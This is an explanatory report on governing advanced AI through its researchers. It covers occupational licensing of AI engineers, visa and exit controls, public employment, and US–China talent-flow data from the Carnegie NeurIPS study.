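# Governing AI through its researchers: licensing, visas, travel controls and public employment

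## What does it mean to govern AI through the people who build it?

AI governance is the set of laws, policies and agreements that governments and other institutions use to try to influence how artificial intelligence is developed and used. Most proposals for governing the most advanced systems target computer chips, the models themselves or the companies that train them, but a smaller number target people. A government can require a permit to work as an AI engineer, turn away a foreign researcher, stop one of its own from leaving, pay specialists to spend a year in a ministry, found a public laboratory, or agree with other governments that nobody should pursue a certain line of research. These are people-based measures, which are policies that change who may do AI work, where they live, who employs them or what they work on.

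AI researchers develop new methods or models. AI engineers build AI systems for use, and they are the usual target of licensing proposals. The same person may well do both at a frontier lab, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, while safety research aims to prevent, detect or limit harm from them. Plenty of work is hard to classify. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully can make it both safer and more useful.

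### Where human skill enters

Developers build a general-purpose AI model in stages, some of which need much more labour than others. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that begins with workers collecting and cleaning data, which often takes a lot of labour. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips then adjust the model over weeks or months until it captures the patterns in billions or trillions of examples. This stage mainly requires data and computing power (compute). In post-training, developers refine the model with further examples and with rewards for good answers. This takes less compute but a lot of labour, although artificially generated data is reducing the labour needed. Developers then connect the model to other software, release it and keep updating it. Building a leading system from scratch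 costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Some of that labour is data labelling, which companies can contract out across borders. The scarce skill is deciding what to try. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on final training runs. The rest went on training that did not directly feed into a public product, and somebody had to choose those experiments. They also cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Both figures are rough, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues ask labs to publish better ones.

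The number of people involved can be small. According to *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from Hugging Face, a company that trains openly available models, two or three people with enough compute could probably now pretrain a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. But that estimate is for repeating a known design. Going beyond the frontier takes people who can guess which untested ideas are worth the compute. Researchers call this "taste", and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI agents might take over some parts of research but leave human labour as the bottleneck in others, partly because the agents lack it.

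Taste is a form of tacit knowledge, know-how that people learn by working with others and that is hard to write down. In the classic study, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that bomb design depends so heavily on tacit knowledge that nuclear weapons would, in a qualified sense, become uninvented if designers stopped work and trained no successors. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes a case in which a lack of tacit knowledge delayed engineers but did not stop them. Iranian engineers had all the materials they needed to make centrifuges, but the machines kept destroying themselves because technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands. A drop of sweat is more than enough to unbalance a centrifuge spinning at 60,000 to 80,000 revolutions a minute. The engineers worked out for themselves that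 the technicians needed fabric gloves, after losing some centrifuges and probably a few weeks.

In AI, the equivalents are bugs and dead ends. Hugging Face points out that published reports show only what worked. Its own team had to restart one training run after a trillion tokens (fragments of text). The company then published much of this experience for free, which suggests that a fair amount of AI's tacit knowledge stays tacit only because its owners have no reason to publish it. A June 2025 Wall Street Journal article, in a passage reprinted in Law in Action's *Can AI Do That?*, reported the stronger view that the top handful of researchers have built up "tribal knowledge" that is almost impossible to replicate. The phrase came from a researcher, and the article was about a hiring spree, which is a reason to give it somewhat less weight.

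### Four things a measure can change

| What changes | Measure | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Who may do the work | Licensing | A legal bar on doing certain work without a permit that the authority can withdraw |
| | Registration | A duty to be on an official list, with or without a test of competence |
| | Certification | A recognised, usually voluntary attestation of competence |
| Where people may live | Visa rules | Conditions for entering a country to study or work |
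| | Exit controls | A duty to obtain state approval before going abroad, or an outright prohibition (an exit ban) |
| Who employs them | Fellowships and secondments | Temporary posts, often in government; after a secondment the person normally returns to the old employer |
| | Public research institutions | Bodies, funded mainly by the state, that employ researchers outside industry |
| What they may work on | Research limits | Rules or agreements that forbid or redirect certain lines of research |

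The labels in the first group can easily mislead. The important distinction is whether a person without the credential may lawfully do the job. Under voluntary certification, as described by both OPLR (2025), the Utah office that reviews the state's occupational rules, and Vermont Statutes' *§ 3101a. Definitions* (2020), anyone may do the work, but only certified people may use the title. But OPLR warns that states use these words loosely, so a "registration" may function as a licence and a "licence" may be voluntary in practice.

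Governments mostly have to persuade researchers to work for them. In *AI Policy Levers*, Fischer, Leung and colleagues (2021) looked at whether the United States could draft top AI researchers under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to supply goods and services for national defence. The act provides for a reserve of industry experts who would serve in government during an emergency, but members join by application, so the government cannot force anyone to join. AI safety or security institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, are important public employers. These government bodies test advanced AI models and study their risks.

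### How a measure could make AI safer or more dangerous

A visa or a licence changes the situation of some people but does not directly change a model, so it can affect safety only through those people.

Controls on researchers would most obviously affect AI through the pace of capability research. Fewer researchers should mean slower progress, but how much slower depends on whether a lab can use chips in their place. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this with two models and got opposite answers. In their baseline model, compute and research labour are strong substitutes, so a lab that lost people could replace them with more compute. In the alternative, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the two are strong complements, and a shortage of either holds up the work. If chips are the scarcer of the two,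 losing a few researchers mainly shortens the wait for compute. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Slower progress helps if safety research and lawmaking catch up in the meantime, but it may hurt if only the more careful developers slow down.

These measures also affect how much safety research gets done. A fellowship that funds it increases the amount, while a hard licensing exam or a refused visa can reduce it, since safety researchers need the same permits and visas as other AI researchers.

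Another consideration is oversight capacity, a government's ability to understand, test and check what AI developers do. This capacity is currently low. Bengio and colleagues find that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop, safeguard and evaluate most advanced models, particularly those used only internally. *Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (2024) compares the technical tools assumed in American, European and Chinese policy documents with the tools researchers actually have, and argues for closer work between technical experts and policymakers. Officials who have trained models themselves would know better what to ask a lab, but their expertise wouldn't stop the lab from withholding answers as trade secrets.

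Researchers who change jobs sometimes start companies, so a measure that affects job changes can also alter the number of rival developers. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, went on to found Safe Superintelligence. More rivals probably means more pressure to release early, but it also means less power for any one firm, so changing the number of rivals could do good or harm.

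Know-how leaks when the people who have it move. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees now work. Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to extract confidential information from prospective hires. The allegation is unproven. With nuclear weapons, Carrigan found that states that built a bomb almost never recruited foreigners for significant work. Instead, they sent their own scientists abroad to train and then brought them home. After the Cold War, the United States paid Russian weapons scientists not to emigrate, while Russia trained hundreds of Iranians at its reactor sites. If AI resembles this, a student who goes home may carry more know-how than a star researcher who changes employers. That is an argument for vetting students, and equally for letting the trained ones stay.

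The remaining route is an engineer's power to refuse unsafe work. An engineer with other job offers can say no to a manager. A licence might strengthen that position by attaching professional duties to the job, while a visa tied to one employer weakens it. Axios reports that some researchers already fear their bargaining power will shrink as AI systems automate more of the work. If they are right, both this route and the first will become less effective over time.

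A single measure usually has several effects at once, and they can conflict. Fischer and colleagues, assessing visa policy by its effect on national security, judged that stricter vetting could prevent some espionage but would also cut American companies and universities off from talent. More generous visas, in their assessment, could fill the skills gap but would also open a channel for illicit technology transfer. Safety involves a similar conflict, since refusing a visa to protect know-how may also exclude a safety researcher or send a gifted engineer to a less careful lab.

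### A hundred researchers change jobs

As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 researchers leave a lab of 1,000 for a public body of 50. The lab shrinks by 10%, to 900, while the public body triples in size, to 150. If the lab then hires 100 other people, it is back at 1,000, and the public body still has 150.

Counterfactual replacement is the idea that the effect of a person's move is the difference between what happens and what would have happened without it, when somebody else would often have filled the post. The idea comes from writing on career choice, including *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference* (MacAskill, 2014). The usual illustration, which the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours repeats in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), is a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. She has saved fewer than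 100 additional lives, because another surgeon would probably have taken the job. 80,000 Hours still thought the argument was good but had come to doubt its relevance to real choices, partly because people used it to dismiss the direct harm of the jobs they took.

Full replacement is an extreme case. If the newcomers are 80% as productive as the people who left, the lab has lost the equivalent of 20 researchers, or 2%. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier labs, not just researchers, doubled or tripled each year between 2023 and 2025. If the lab cannot replace the leavers at once but its research staff grows at that rate, 900 people will become 1,000 again in five to eight weeks. The lab would stay that far behind its own plan unless it hired faster.

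Headcount is also an imperfect measure of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues measure growth in effort by weighting each input by its share of spending. If salaries are a third of spending, losing 10% of researchers cuts effort by only about 3%, provided chips can partly make up for the lost people. If they can't, and people are the scarcer input, the cut is closer to 10%.

The effect also depends on where the replacements come from. If the lab hires them from a rival, the rival then has vacancies to fill, and the chain of vacancies continues until an employer hires from outside the field or leaves a position unfilled. The field as a whole slows only if a position stays unfilled or goes to a weaker hire. For ordinary engineers, the chain probably ends quickly. For the top people it may not, because companies repeatedly pay to recruit or keep the same small group, as Axios describes,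 and departures interrupt projects that depend on teams staying together.

The effect depends on what the hundred who left had been working on. Suppose the lab had 100 safety researchers and 900 capability researchers, and half of the leavers came from each group, since a public body with a safety mission would tend to attract safety researchers. If the lab then fills every vacancy with a capability researcher, it has 50 safety researchers and 950 capability researchers. A measure that appeared to slow the lab has halved its safety team and enlarged its capability team.

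The public body's gain also depends on whom it could have hired instead. If it could have filled the hundred posts from universities, it gains only to the extent that the lab's people are better than those candidates. Still, its gain is more lasting than the lab's loss, because the lab can reduce its own loss by hiring replacements without reducing the public body's gain. The claim that public hiring builds oversight capacity is therefore easier to support than the claim that it slows a lab down.

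### Two tests

A people-based measure has to pass two tests. The first is feasibility, which means that a legislature can define the people and work it covers, an authority can enforce it, someone will pay for it, and it stays within the law, including constitutional rights and treaties. The second is its net effect on safety, which is the total effect through all the routes, after allowing for any researchers who are replaced, compared with what would have happened without the measure. Weeks of delay, extra inspectors and leaked know-how have no common unit, so the total is a judgement on which people can reasonably differ.

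A policy that passes one test may still fail the other. A government could cheaply set up a voluntary register of AI engineers, but it would change nothing in any lab if being on it had no consequences. A worldwide halt to some dangerous line of research might do a great deal for safety, but only if outsiders could tell what a few people with access to a data centre were working on.

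## Where do AI researchers work, and what makes them move?

A government can license or employ only the researchers within its reach, so the effect of such measures depends on where researchers live and how readily they leave. The most detailed recent count is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026 by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of the think tank's China centre. It covers people with papers at NeurIPS, one of the leading machine-learning conferences. More of the 2025 group worked in China than in the United States, which had a large lead in 2022.

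### The Carnegie China count

NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors in 2025. Ma and Yang traced 10,280 of these authors, about 40%, from first degree to current employer. They used AI tools to process the career histories that researchers enter themselves on OpenReview, the platform NeurIPS uses for submissions, and people checked the results (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). "Origin" in the study means the country of a person's first degree, not citizenship. According to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*, the study records where people worked in the year after the conference, so the 2025 figures describe workplaces in 2026.

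| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors in the sample | 3,153 | 10,280 |
| Share working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Share working in the US | 46% | 34% |
| Share with a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Share with a first degree from the US | 20% | 13% |
| Of those with Chinese first degrees, share working in China | 57% | 69% |
| Of those with US first degrees, share working in the US | about 90% | 89% |

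China's share rose because its universities produced more of the authors and because more of those authors stayed, and the two causes mattered about equally. Authors with Chinese first degrees who stayed made up 26% of the sample in 2022 and 40% in 2025. If only 57% of the 2025 authors with Chinese first degrees had stayed, as in 2022, the 2025 figure would have been about 33%. So only about half of the increase came from people's decisions about where to live, which visa rules or exit controls could affect.

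The number of researchers working in the United States appears to have grown even as the American share fell, so the fall doesn't mean that researchers left. NeurIPS had 9,617 authors in 2022, and if the samples represent all authors, the number working in the United States rose from roughly 4,500 to 8,800, while the number in China rose from about 2,600 to 10,400.

The shift also began before the most recent American restrictions. Mint's *China could yet trump the US in a global scramble*, an opinion column from July 2025, cites an earlier count in which the American share fell from 59% in 2019 to 42% in 2022, while China's rose from 11% to 28%. (The 2022 figures differ slightly from those in the table.)

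### What the 30-to-1 ratio counts

The Carnegie Endowment study also gives a ratio of 30 to 1 for the "balance of talent flows" between the two countries, down from 46 to 1 in 2022. Some newspapers have presented this as a count of journeys. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, reports one researcher making "the opposite journey" for every 30 Chinese researchers in the United States, and EdexLive reports one who "made the reverse move".

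The ratio compares two groups of residents. Thirty people with a Chinese first degree work in the United States for every person with an American first degree who works in China. Someone who took a first degree in Beijing and a doctorate in Pittsburgh and then went home counts as having stayed in China. A Chinese citizen who went to college in California and returned counts as an American-origin researcher working in China. The ratio therefore doesn't measure how many people moved in 2025 or how many Chinese researchers have gone back.

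The sample has more than four times as many people with Chinese first degrees as with American ones. After adjusting for that difference, a person with a Chinese first degree was about seven times as likely to work in the United States as a person with an American first degree was to work in China.

The smaller group in the ratio contains very few people. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that 38% of top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities, and Ma and Yang found that this share had risen four percentage points by 2025. That would be roughly 1,500 people in the 2025 sample, which, at a ratio of 30, implies only about 50 going the other way. The same arithmetic gives about a dozen for 2022, so the apparent fall in the ratio from 46 to 30 could easily be noise.

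The study reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China. Both figures match the number of authors who work in the country minus the number who took their first degree there, so they combine moves made over whole careers and need the same caution.

### Conference authors and lab staff

NeurIPS authors are easy to count, but they differ from the staff of frontier labs. A company that keeps its research secret drops out of the data even if nobody leaves it. Hindustan Times notes that the sample over-represents academia and under-represents industry. Ma and Yang think this bias affects the direction of the results for Europe but not for the United States or China. Still, Peking University replaced Google as the top institution between 2022 and 2025, which could reflect either a change in what Google publishes or a change in where people work.

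The few figures on lab staff vary widely. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites an analysis by The Economist which found that 15% of the contributors to GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, had at least one degree from a Chinese university. That is far below the 42% or so among conference authors in the United States, although a list of contributors may include people who are not researchers. But at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, eight of 12 new recruits in mid-2025 had graduated from universities in mainland China, according to the Mint column. The same column describes a Stanford study of the more than 200 authors on the technical papers of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, which found that half had never left China for education or work.

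Broader definitions of "AI researcher" give different rankings, so any claim that one country has the most needs to state its definition. 凤凰网 reports that Digital Science, a research-data company, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), counts "AI authors and inventors". According to The Indian Express' *India has 50K-strong AI talent pool but leads world in net outflows* (2026), the index lists 220,520 of them in the United States, followed by 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. China's absence from the top three is hard to reconcile with Digital Science's figure and suggests that the index misses many people in China.

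### How many are still arriving?

The Carnegie count measures where people have ended up. The AI Index is meant to measure movement in each year, and its 2026 edition has a much more alarming result for the United States. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone. By these figures, if the number was 100 in 2017, it was still about 55 a year before the latest count and then dropped to 11.

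But the underlying chart shows net flows, which are arrivals minus departures, and a net flow can fall much faster than arrivals do. Suppose 100 researchers arrive in one year and 50 leave, for a net gain of 50. If 80 arrive the next year and 70 leave, the net gain is 10, a fall of 80%, though arrivals fell by only 20%. The United States still had the largest net inflow of the 19 countries in the chart. India had the largest net outflow in 2025, and its losses have tended to rise and fall with American gains.

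A much broader measure shows a smaller decline. BCG's *Global Mobility of Highly Skilled Talent Falls Nearly 12%* (2026), a consultancy's press release, reports that cross-border moves by AI specialists fell 12% worldwide in 2025. BCG tracks people with at least a bachelor's degree, so most of those it counts are probably more like engineers than NeurIPS authors. It also found that the United States lost share in AI talent while gaining share in BCG's other three talent categories, which is at least consistent with the direction of the Stanford figure.

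The Stanford and Carnegie results can both be right. New arrivals are few compared with the people already in a country, so a sharp fall in arrivals takes years to change the total. *Trung Quốc khó thu hút nhân tài AI nước ngoài*, Báo Mới's Vietnamese summary of the New York Times article, quotes Yingyi Ma, a sociologist at Syracuse University, who points out that most of the researchers in the Carnegie sample decided years ago to study or work in America. She expects any loss of appeal to build up over decades. The 2025 figures therefore cannot show whether the visa changes of 2025 and 2026 had an effect.

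### From doctorate to industry

Researchers also move between sectors, which matters for governments that want to hire them. The education chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose 22% between 2022 and 2024. It adds that the "share" going to industry stayed flat and all the growth went to academia.

These statements conflict, because if academia took all the growth, industry's share must have fallen. Wally Boston's *AI in Academia* (2026) quotes industry's share of new AI PhDs as 77% in 2022 and 62.75% in 2024. There were 122 graduates in 2024 for every 100 in 2022, so the number entering industry stayed flat, at about 77 for every 100 graduates in 2022. Academia took 31.59% in 2024, which leaves less than 6% for government and everything else.

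The figures do not show whether more graduates preferred universities or companies had stopped increasing their hiring. The second explanation would be much less encouraging for a public laboratory that hopes to compete with industry for the people it wants most.

### Why researchers move, or don't

Established researchers seem to move between countries less often than news stories about star recruits suggest. In a Carnegie Endowment commentary, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed up on an earlier sample of 675 NeurIPS 2019 authors, tracking the 100 Chinese researchers who were then at American organisations. KrASIA reports that by 2025, 87 were still in the United States, ten had returned to China and three had gone elsewhere. China's higher retention rate is therefore probably due more to young people who never left than to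 experienced researchers who came back.

The evidence on motives is weaker. It comes mostly from interviews with people who moved, and from recruiters, who benefit from describing the market as busy. Mint's *China’s best and brightest tech talent is going back to China* follows a Beijing headhunter whose clients let him promise salaries that match or exceed Silicon Valley pay. Damien Ma also says that Chinese pay is now fairly close to Silicon Valley levels, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026). If so, pay is no longer a strong reason to leave China, though that doesn't make it a reason to return.

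The quality of the work and colleagues probably matters at least as much. Sheehan told KrASIA that five or ten years ago researchers had to move to the United States to do the best AI research, but that by 2025 China had many openings at the forefront. Kevin Xu, an investor quoted by Báo Mới, thinks a job at DeepSeek is now about as prestigious as one at OpenAI. A country's appeal also depends on a person's specialism. An engineer who left Apple for China in 2018 told CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* that he went for the country's hardware suppliers and engineers, and that he would have needed to be in Silicon Valley to lead in AI.

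Returnees interviewed by Mint also mentioned immigration policy, worsening US-China relations, and the difficulty of reaching leadership positions in America as a Chinese person. Some wanted more professional freedom, which could include freedom to publish but could equally mean freedom to choose projects or run a team. One, a former Yale professor, recalled that the first Trump administration had restricted the entry of a doctoral student who worked with him. He studies the inside of cells, so his case is only indirect evidence about AI.

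There is less evidence on how computing power and family affect researchers' moves. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Indian Express, and this money pays for chips among other things. Yet a growing share of Chinese graduates stayed in China, so access to the most compute cannot be decisive for most conference authors, though it may well be for the few who want to train the largest models.

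### What a government can change

Governments control immigration status more directly than any other factor. They decide who may enter, how long each person may stay and whether a spouse may come and work, so they can also influence some family decisions. China can also use exit controls to keep its researchers from leaving, which Xu gives as another reason why they stay. The 69% who stayed may therefore include some who would have preferred to go.

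This power may be most effective at the point of admission to graduate school. MIT Technology Review's *Four things you need to know about China's AI talent pool* (2024) reports that, among the 2022 authors, 80% of those who went to graduate school in the United States stayed there to work, and 90% of those who went in China stayed in China. Some surely chose their university because they already wanted to live in that country, so students admitted to extra places would stay at slightly lower rates.

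Money gives governments less control. They can set salaries in their own institutions, but they are unlikely to match the $100 million signing bonuses that Meta reportedly offered in 2025. They can fund public computing and research grants, and Chinese national and local governments offer returnees housing subsidies and startup funding. China has spent two years courting foreign scientists with grants and a new visa. Yet Hindustan Times calculates that 97% of the Carnegie authors who worked in China had taken their first degree there. As with American visa limits, the effects take time to show, so it is too early to call the Chinese campaign a failure.

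Good colleagues are even harder for a government to provide by decree. It can fund universities for decades, as China did, and hope that strong groups form and attract other researchers. Freedom to publish is easier to grant, at least in public labs, where the state can write it into employment terms. In private labs the employer usually decides, and a researcher who wants to publish may have to change jobs.

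## How would licensing AI engineers work?

A private lab also usually decides what its engineers build and how soon to release it. An engineer who thinks a release is unsafe can object, but she can rarely cite a binding professional rule. Supporters of licensing want a professional code that forbids unsafe work. A board could take away the licence of anyone who broke it.

The fullest proposal is *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) by Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University. Her premise is that harmful AI comes from bad engineering decisions. Her opening example is the hundreds of tools that developers built during the pandemic to diagnose COVID-19 and predict its spread, some of which went from design to deployment within four weeks. Reviewers later found basic errors in how developers had trained and tested the tools. One review of 62 models found none fit for clinical use, although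 hospitals were already using such tools. Sharma's system would treat errors like these as malpractice.

### From degree to disciplinary hearing

Engineers would start with an accredited education. Many leading universities already teach AI degrees with similar courses, but according to Sharma very few require any study of safety, security or ethics. She would make those subjects compulsory. In an earlier essay, *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023), she let the licensing body decide whether applicants also need an exam or some years of work experience.

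Congress would then create a federal licensing board. American states normally issue professional licences, but Sharma prefers a single board because the technology crosses borders easily. The board would include engineers and lay members, who would represent the public.

The board would first define which work requires a licence. Sharma wants the board to do this because it can revise a definition more easily than Congress. She says AI engineering must include training models and probably includes configuring them, but she leaves open whether it includes testing them or compiling their training data. The board could later create several grades of licence, or open some tasks to unlicensed people, much as nurse practitioners now do work that only physicians used to do.

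Licensing would next require binding standards, both technical and ethical. Sharma's model is the manual that American psychiatrists use for diagnosis. Thousands of experts spent six years on it, reviewing the literature, testing draft criteria in the field and taking public comments. She finds the existing AI standards and codes of ethics thin by comparison. A technical standard might require engineers to audit their training data for bias, while an ethical one might forbid a whole product, such as facial recognition for the police.

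Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer who broke the standards. Penalties would range from fines and compulsory training to suspension and loss of the licence. People harmed by an AI system could also sue the engineer for malpractice. Under a "customary care" standard, the court would compare the engineer's conduct with accepted practice in the field, and a jury could not substitute its own view of what was reasonable. Sharma expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, and therefore to hesitate before asking engineers to do anything risky.

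When a large team builds an AI product, it can be hard to say who is responsible for malpractice. Sharma borrows a rule from civil engineering. After a hotel walkway in Kansas City collapsed in 1981 and killed 114 people, an engineer argued that each engineer answered only for his own part of the design. The profession's conduct committee disagreed and held that whoever puts a seal on the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma would likewise hold the person who approves an AI product responsible for all the work on it, from the choice of data to red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults).

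Professions can also use these powers to protect themselves, and Sharma accepts much of this criticism. American cosmetologists need, on average, ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Physicians control medical boards and have used that control to limit the number of doctors. To prevent needless barriers in AI, she would give the licensing board equal numbers of practising and non-practising members and rely on antitrust law to restrain it. Medical boards also discipline too few doctors, partly because they lack money and staff. She would fund the AI board adequately, open its proceedings to the public and perhaps leave enforcement to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission. She would also keep the standards out of statute, because when American doctors invited state legislatures to write practice guidelines into law, patients could no longer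 challenge outdated guidelines in court.

These precautions are sensible, but the more seats go to people who don't build AI, the more the board depends on the minority who do to explain current practice.

### When refusing starts to work

The safety argument for a licence rests mostly on what happens after an engineer refuses to build something harmful. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) describes developers who discover that their hiring tool discriminates against minorities. Fixing it may make the product perform worse, and management is indifferent and may threaten to replace them. The three researchers generalised this example from many conversations with worried developers at conferences. They call this a social dilemma because society would do best if every developer refused, but a developer who refuses alone is likely to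 lose her job and change nothing.

Strümke and colleagues propose a mandatory licence for everyone who develops medium- or high-risk systems. National organisations would keep registers of developers and maintain a common code. Strümke and colleagues expect the chance of replacing a developer who refuses unethical work to be "very small", because any substitute would have the same duty to refuse and could also lose their licence. They also expect licensing to ease the competition between companies, since no company could gain an advantage from unethical work if nobody would do it.

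To use invented figures, suppose an engineer refuses to skip a safety test before a release. Without a licensing requirement, her employer has a 90% chance of finding someone else who will skip it, so 100 such refusals would stop about ten unsafe releases. If licensing cut that chance to 20%, they would stop about 80.

The engineer's own reasons change even more. Suppose her employer dismisses her only if it finds a substitute. Without a licence, refusing means a 90% risk of losing her job for a 10% chance of preventing the harm, which makes sense only if preventing it matters to her more than nine times as much as the job. With a licence, she faces a 20% risk for an 80% chance, so refusing makes sense if preventing the harm matters more than a quarter as much as the job. Many more people would refuse on those terms.

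But 20% is hard to reach, because it is the chance that the employer finds anyone at all. If each licensed candidate had an independent 20% chance of agreeing, an employer who asked ten of them would succeed 89% of the time, and the licence would have achieved almost nothing. Keeping the total at 20% would require each of the ten to have only about a 2% chance of agreeing. So the code must bind nearly everybody who could do the job, and the board must catch enough offenders to deter the rest.

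Research on professional codes supports this emphasis on enforcement. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) cites a study which found that the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, had little effect on software engineers' everyday decisions. It also cites a meta-analysis which found that codes had a discernible effect on unethical behaviour only where organisations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them. A computing association can expel a member, but the member can go on programming. Licensing would make it possible to stop them, although Sharma's account of the medical boards shows that such a power can go underused for decades. Strümke and colleagues concede that professional codes may do less than they hope.

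An employer may also be able to use AI agents to do work that an engineer refuses to do. It would then need only one licence holder who is willing to approve that work.

### Other supporters, and the politics

The other supporters' proposals are narrower or vaguer than Sharma's. The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) says that people who "design, develop, deploy, or oversee" AI systems with "a direct impact on public safety" should meet the same standards as licensed professional engineers. It names energy, water, health care and transport among the critical fields. The proposal's scope depends largely on the word "direct", which fits software that controls a water plant much better than it fits a general-purpose chatbot. The society represents a licensed profession, which stands to gain from extending its model to AI.

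The Herald reported that Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who founded modern AI, told the BBC in 2023 that people who work closely with AI systems need "a kind of certification" and ethical training. He also wanted governments to register AI companies and to track and audit their work. He did not say whether people without the certificate could still do the job, so it is unclear whether he was calling for licensing.

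Mittelstadt wrote that AI development may need to become a formal profession. He thought it odd that governments license professionals such as doctors but not the developers whose systems supplement or replace those professionals' judgement. Because AI developers are a varied group, he suggested starting with those who build high-risk or public-sector systems, such as facial recognition for policing.

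American politics in 2025 and 2026 showed little support for licensing AI engineers. David Evan Harris, a former research manager at Meta, did mention Sharma's paper to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, according to an interview with her published by Fordham University. But the operating licence in a draft AI bill released by members of the House of Representatives in June 2026 was for independent organisations that verify AI systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Operational licence requirement for independent verification organisation* (2026). Existing licences also face opposition. NSPE reports that the Archbridge Institute, a free-market group, treats them as a burden on workers in its 2025 index of state rules, and that a Florida bill included a plan to abolish many licensing boards and eventually the state's board of engineers. The precedents in computing are also discouraging,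 given the failed American exam for software engineers and the dispute over Kenya's bill to register technology practitioners.

Sharma responds that attitudes may change after a wave of lawsuits. She told Fordham University that American doctors lobbied against licensing until so many patients sued them that they began to lobby for it. The customary care standard protects careful professionals from hostile juries, so AI engineers might come to want licences for their own defence. On this account, though, licensing would come only after people had been harmed.

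### Would the licence cover frontier training?

Sharma distinguishes the practice of AI engineering from the science. She argues that people in research labs and open-source communities would not need a licence because they are not building products for the public, just as a physician who studies new treatments in a laboratory is not practising medicine. Yet she also says that AI engineering must include training models. It is unclear which statement applies to someone at a frontier lab who both runs experiments and trains commercial models.

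If the exemption depends on the purpose of the work, an engineer training a model for sale needs a licence, but one training a model for an experiment or internal use does not. By the estimate cited earlier, final training runs are a small part of OpenAI's research computing, so a company could classify much of its training as research. If the exemption depends on the workplace, a company could move all its training into a research division. Either way, unlicensed people could train a dangerous model, and the licence would do little about dangers that arise before release, such as theft of the model or misuse by the company's own staff.

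Sharma's rule about the final seal narrows this gap. An engineer who must answer for the whole product has good reason to demand records of how her unlicensed colleagues trained it, and to withhold approval if they have none. But the company needs her approval only when it wants to release the product. To cover earlier work, the board would have to require a licence for anyone who trains a model above a certain scale or level of ability, whether or not the company plans to sell it. Sharma criticises computing-power thresholds because less powerful models also cause harm. That is a good reason not to rely on such a threshold alone, but a weak reason not to add one to a licence that already covers commercial products.

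Sharma suggests that if the profession prohibited engineers from openly releasing highly capable models, Meta could not force its engineers to help release them. This works only if the open-source exemption protects volunteers and academics but not companies that publish their models.

NSPE's and Mittelstadt's versions probably wouldn't cover frontier training either, because they start from how people will use a system, and a general-purpose model has no settled use during training. As they stand, the proposals suit a hospital's diagnostic tool much better than the work of a frontier lab.

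### Are there standards to enforce?

A licensing board can punish an engineer for breaking a standard only if a standard exists. Bryan Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, calls early attempts to write standards for AI vague and diffuse. His example is the voluntary risk framework from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The framework lists principles such as safety and fairness but leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement, and its drafters acknowledge that experts do not agree on how to measure the risks reliably.

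Sharma replies that some standards already exist, such as understanding the statistics behind models, testing for discriminatory behaviour and red-teaming systems. She adds that no profession began with a complete rulebook, and that a minimum standard can at least prohibit the worst practices. She sees the field's immaturity as a reason to professionalise it, because doing so would force engineers to work out common standards.

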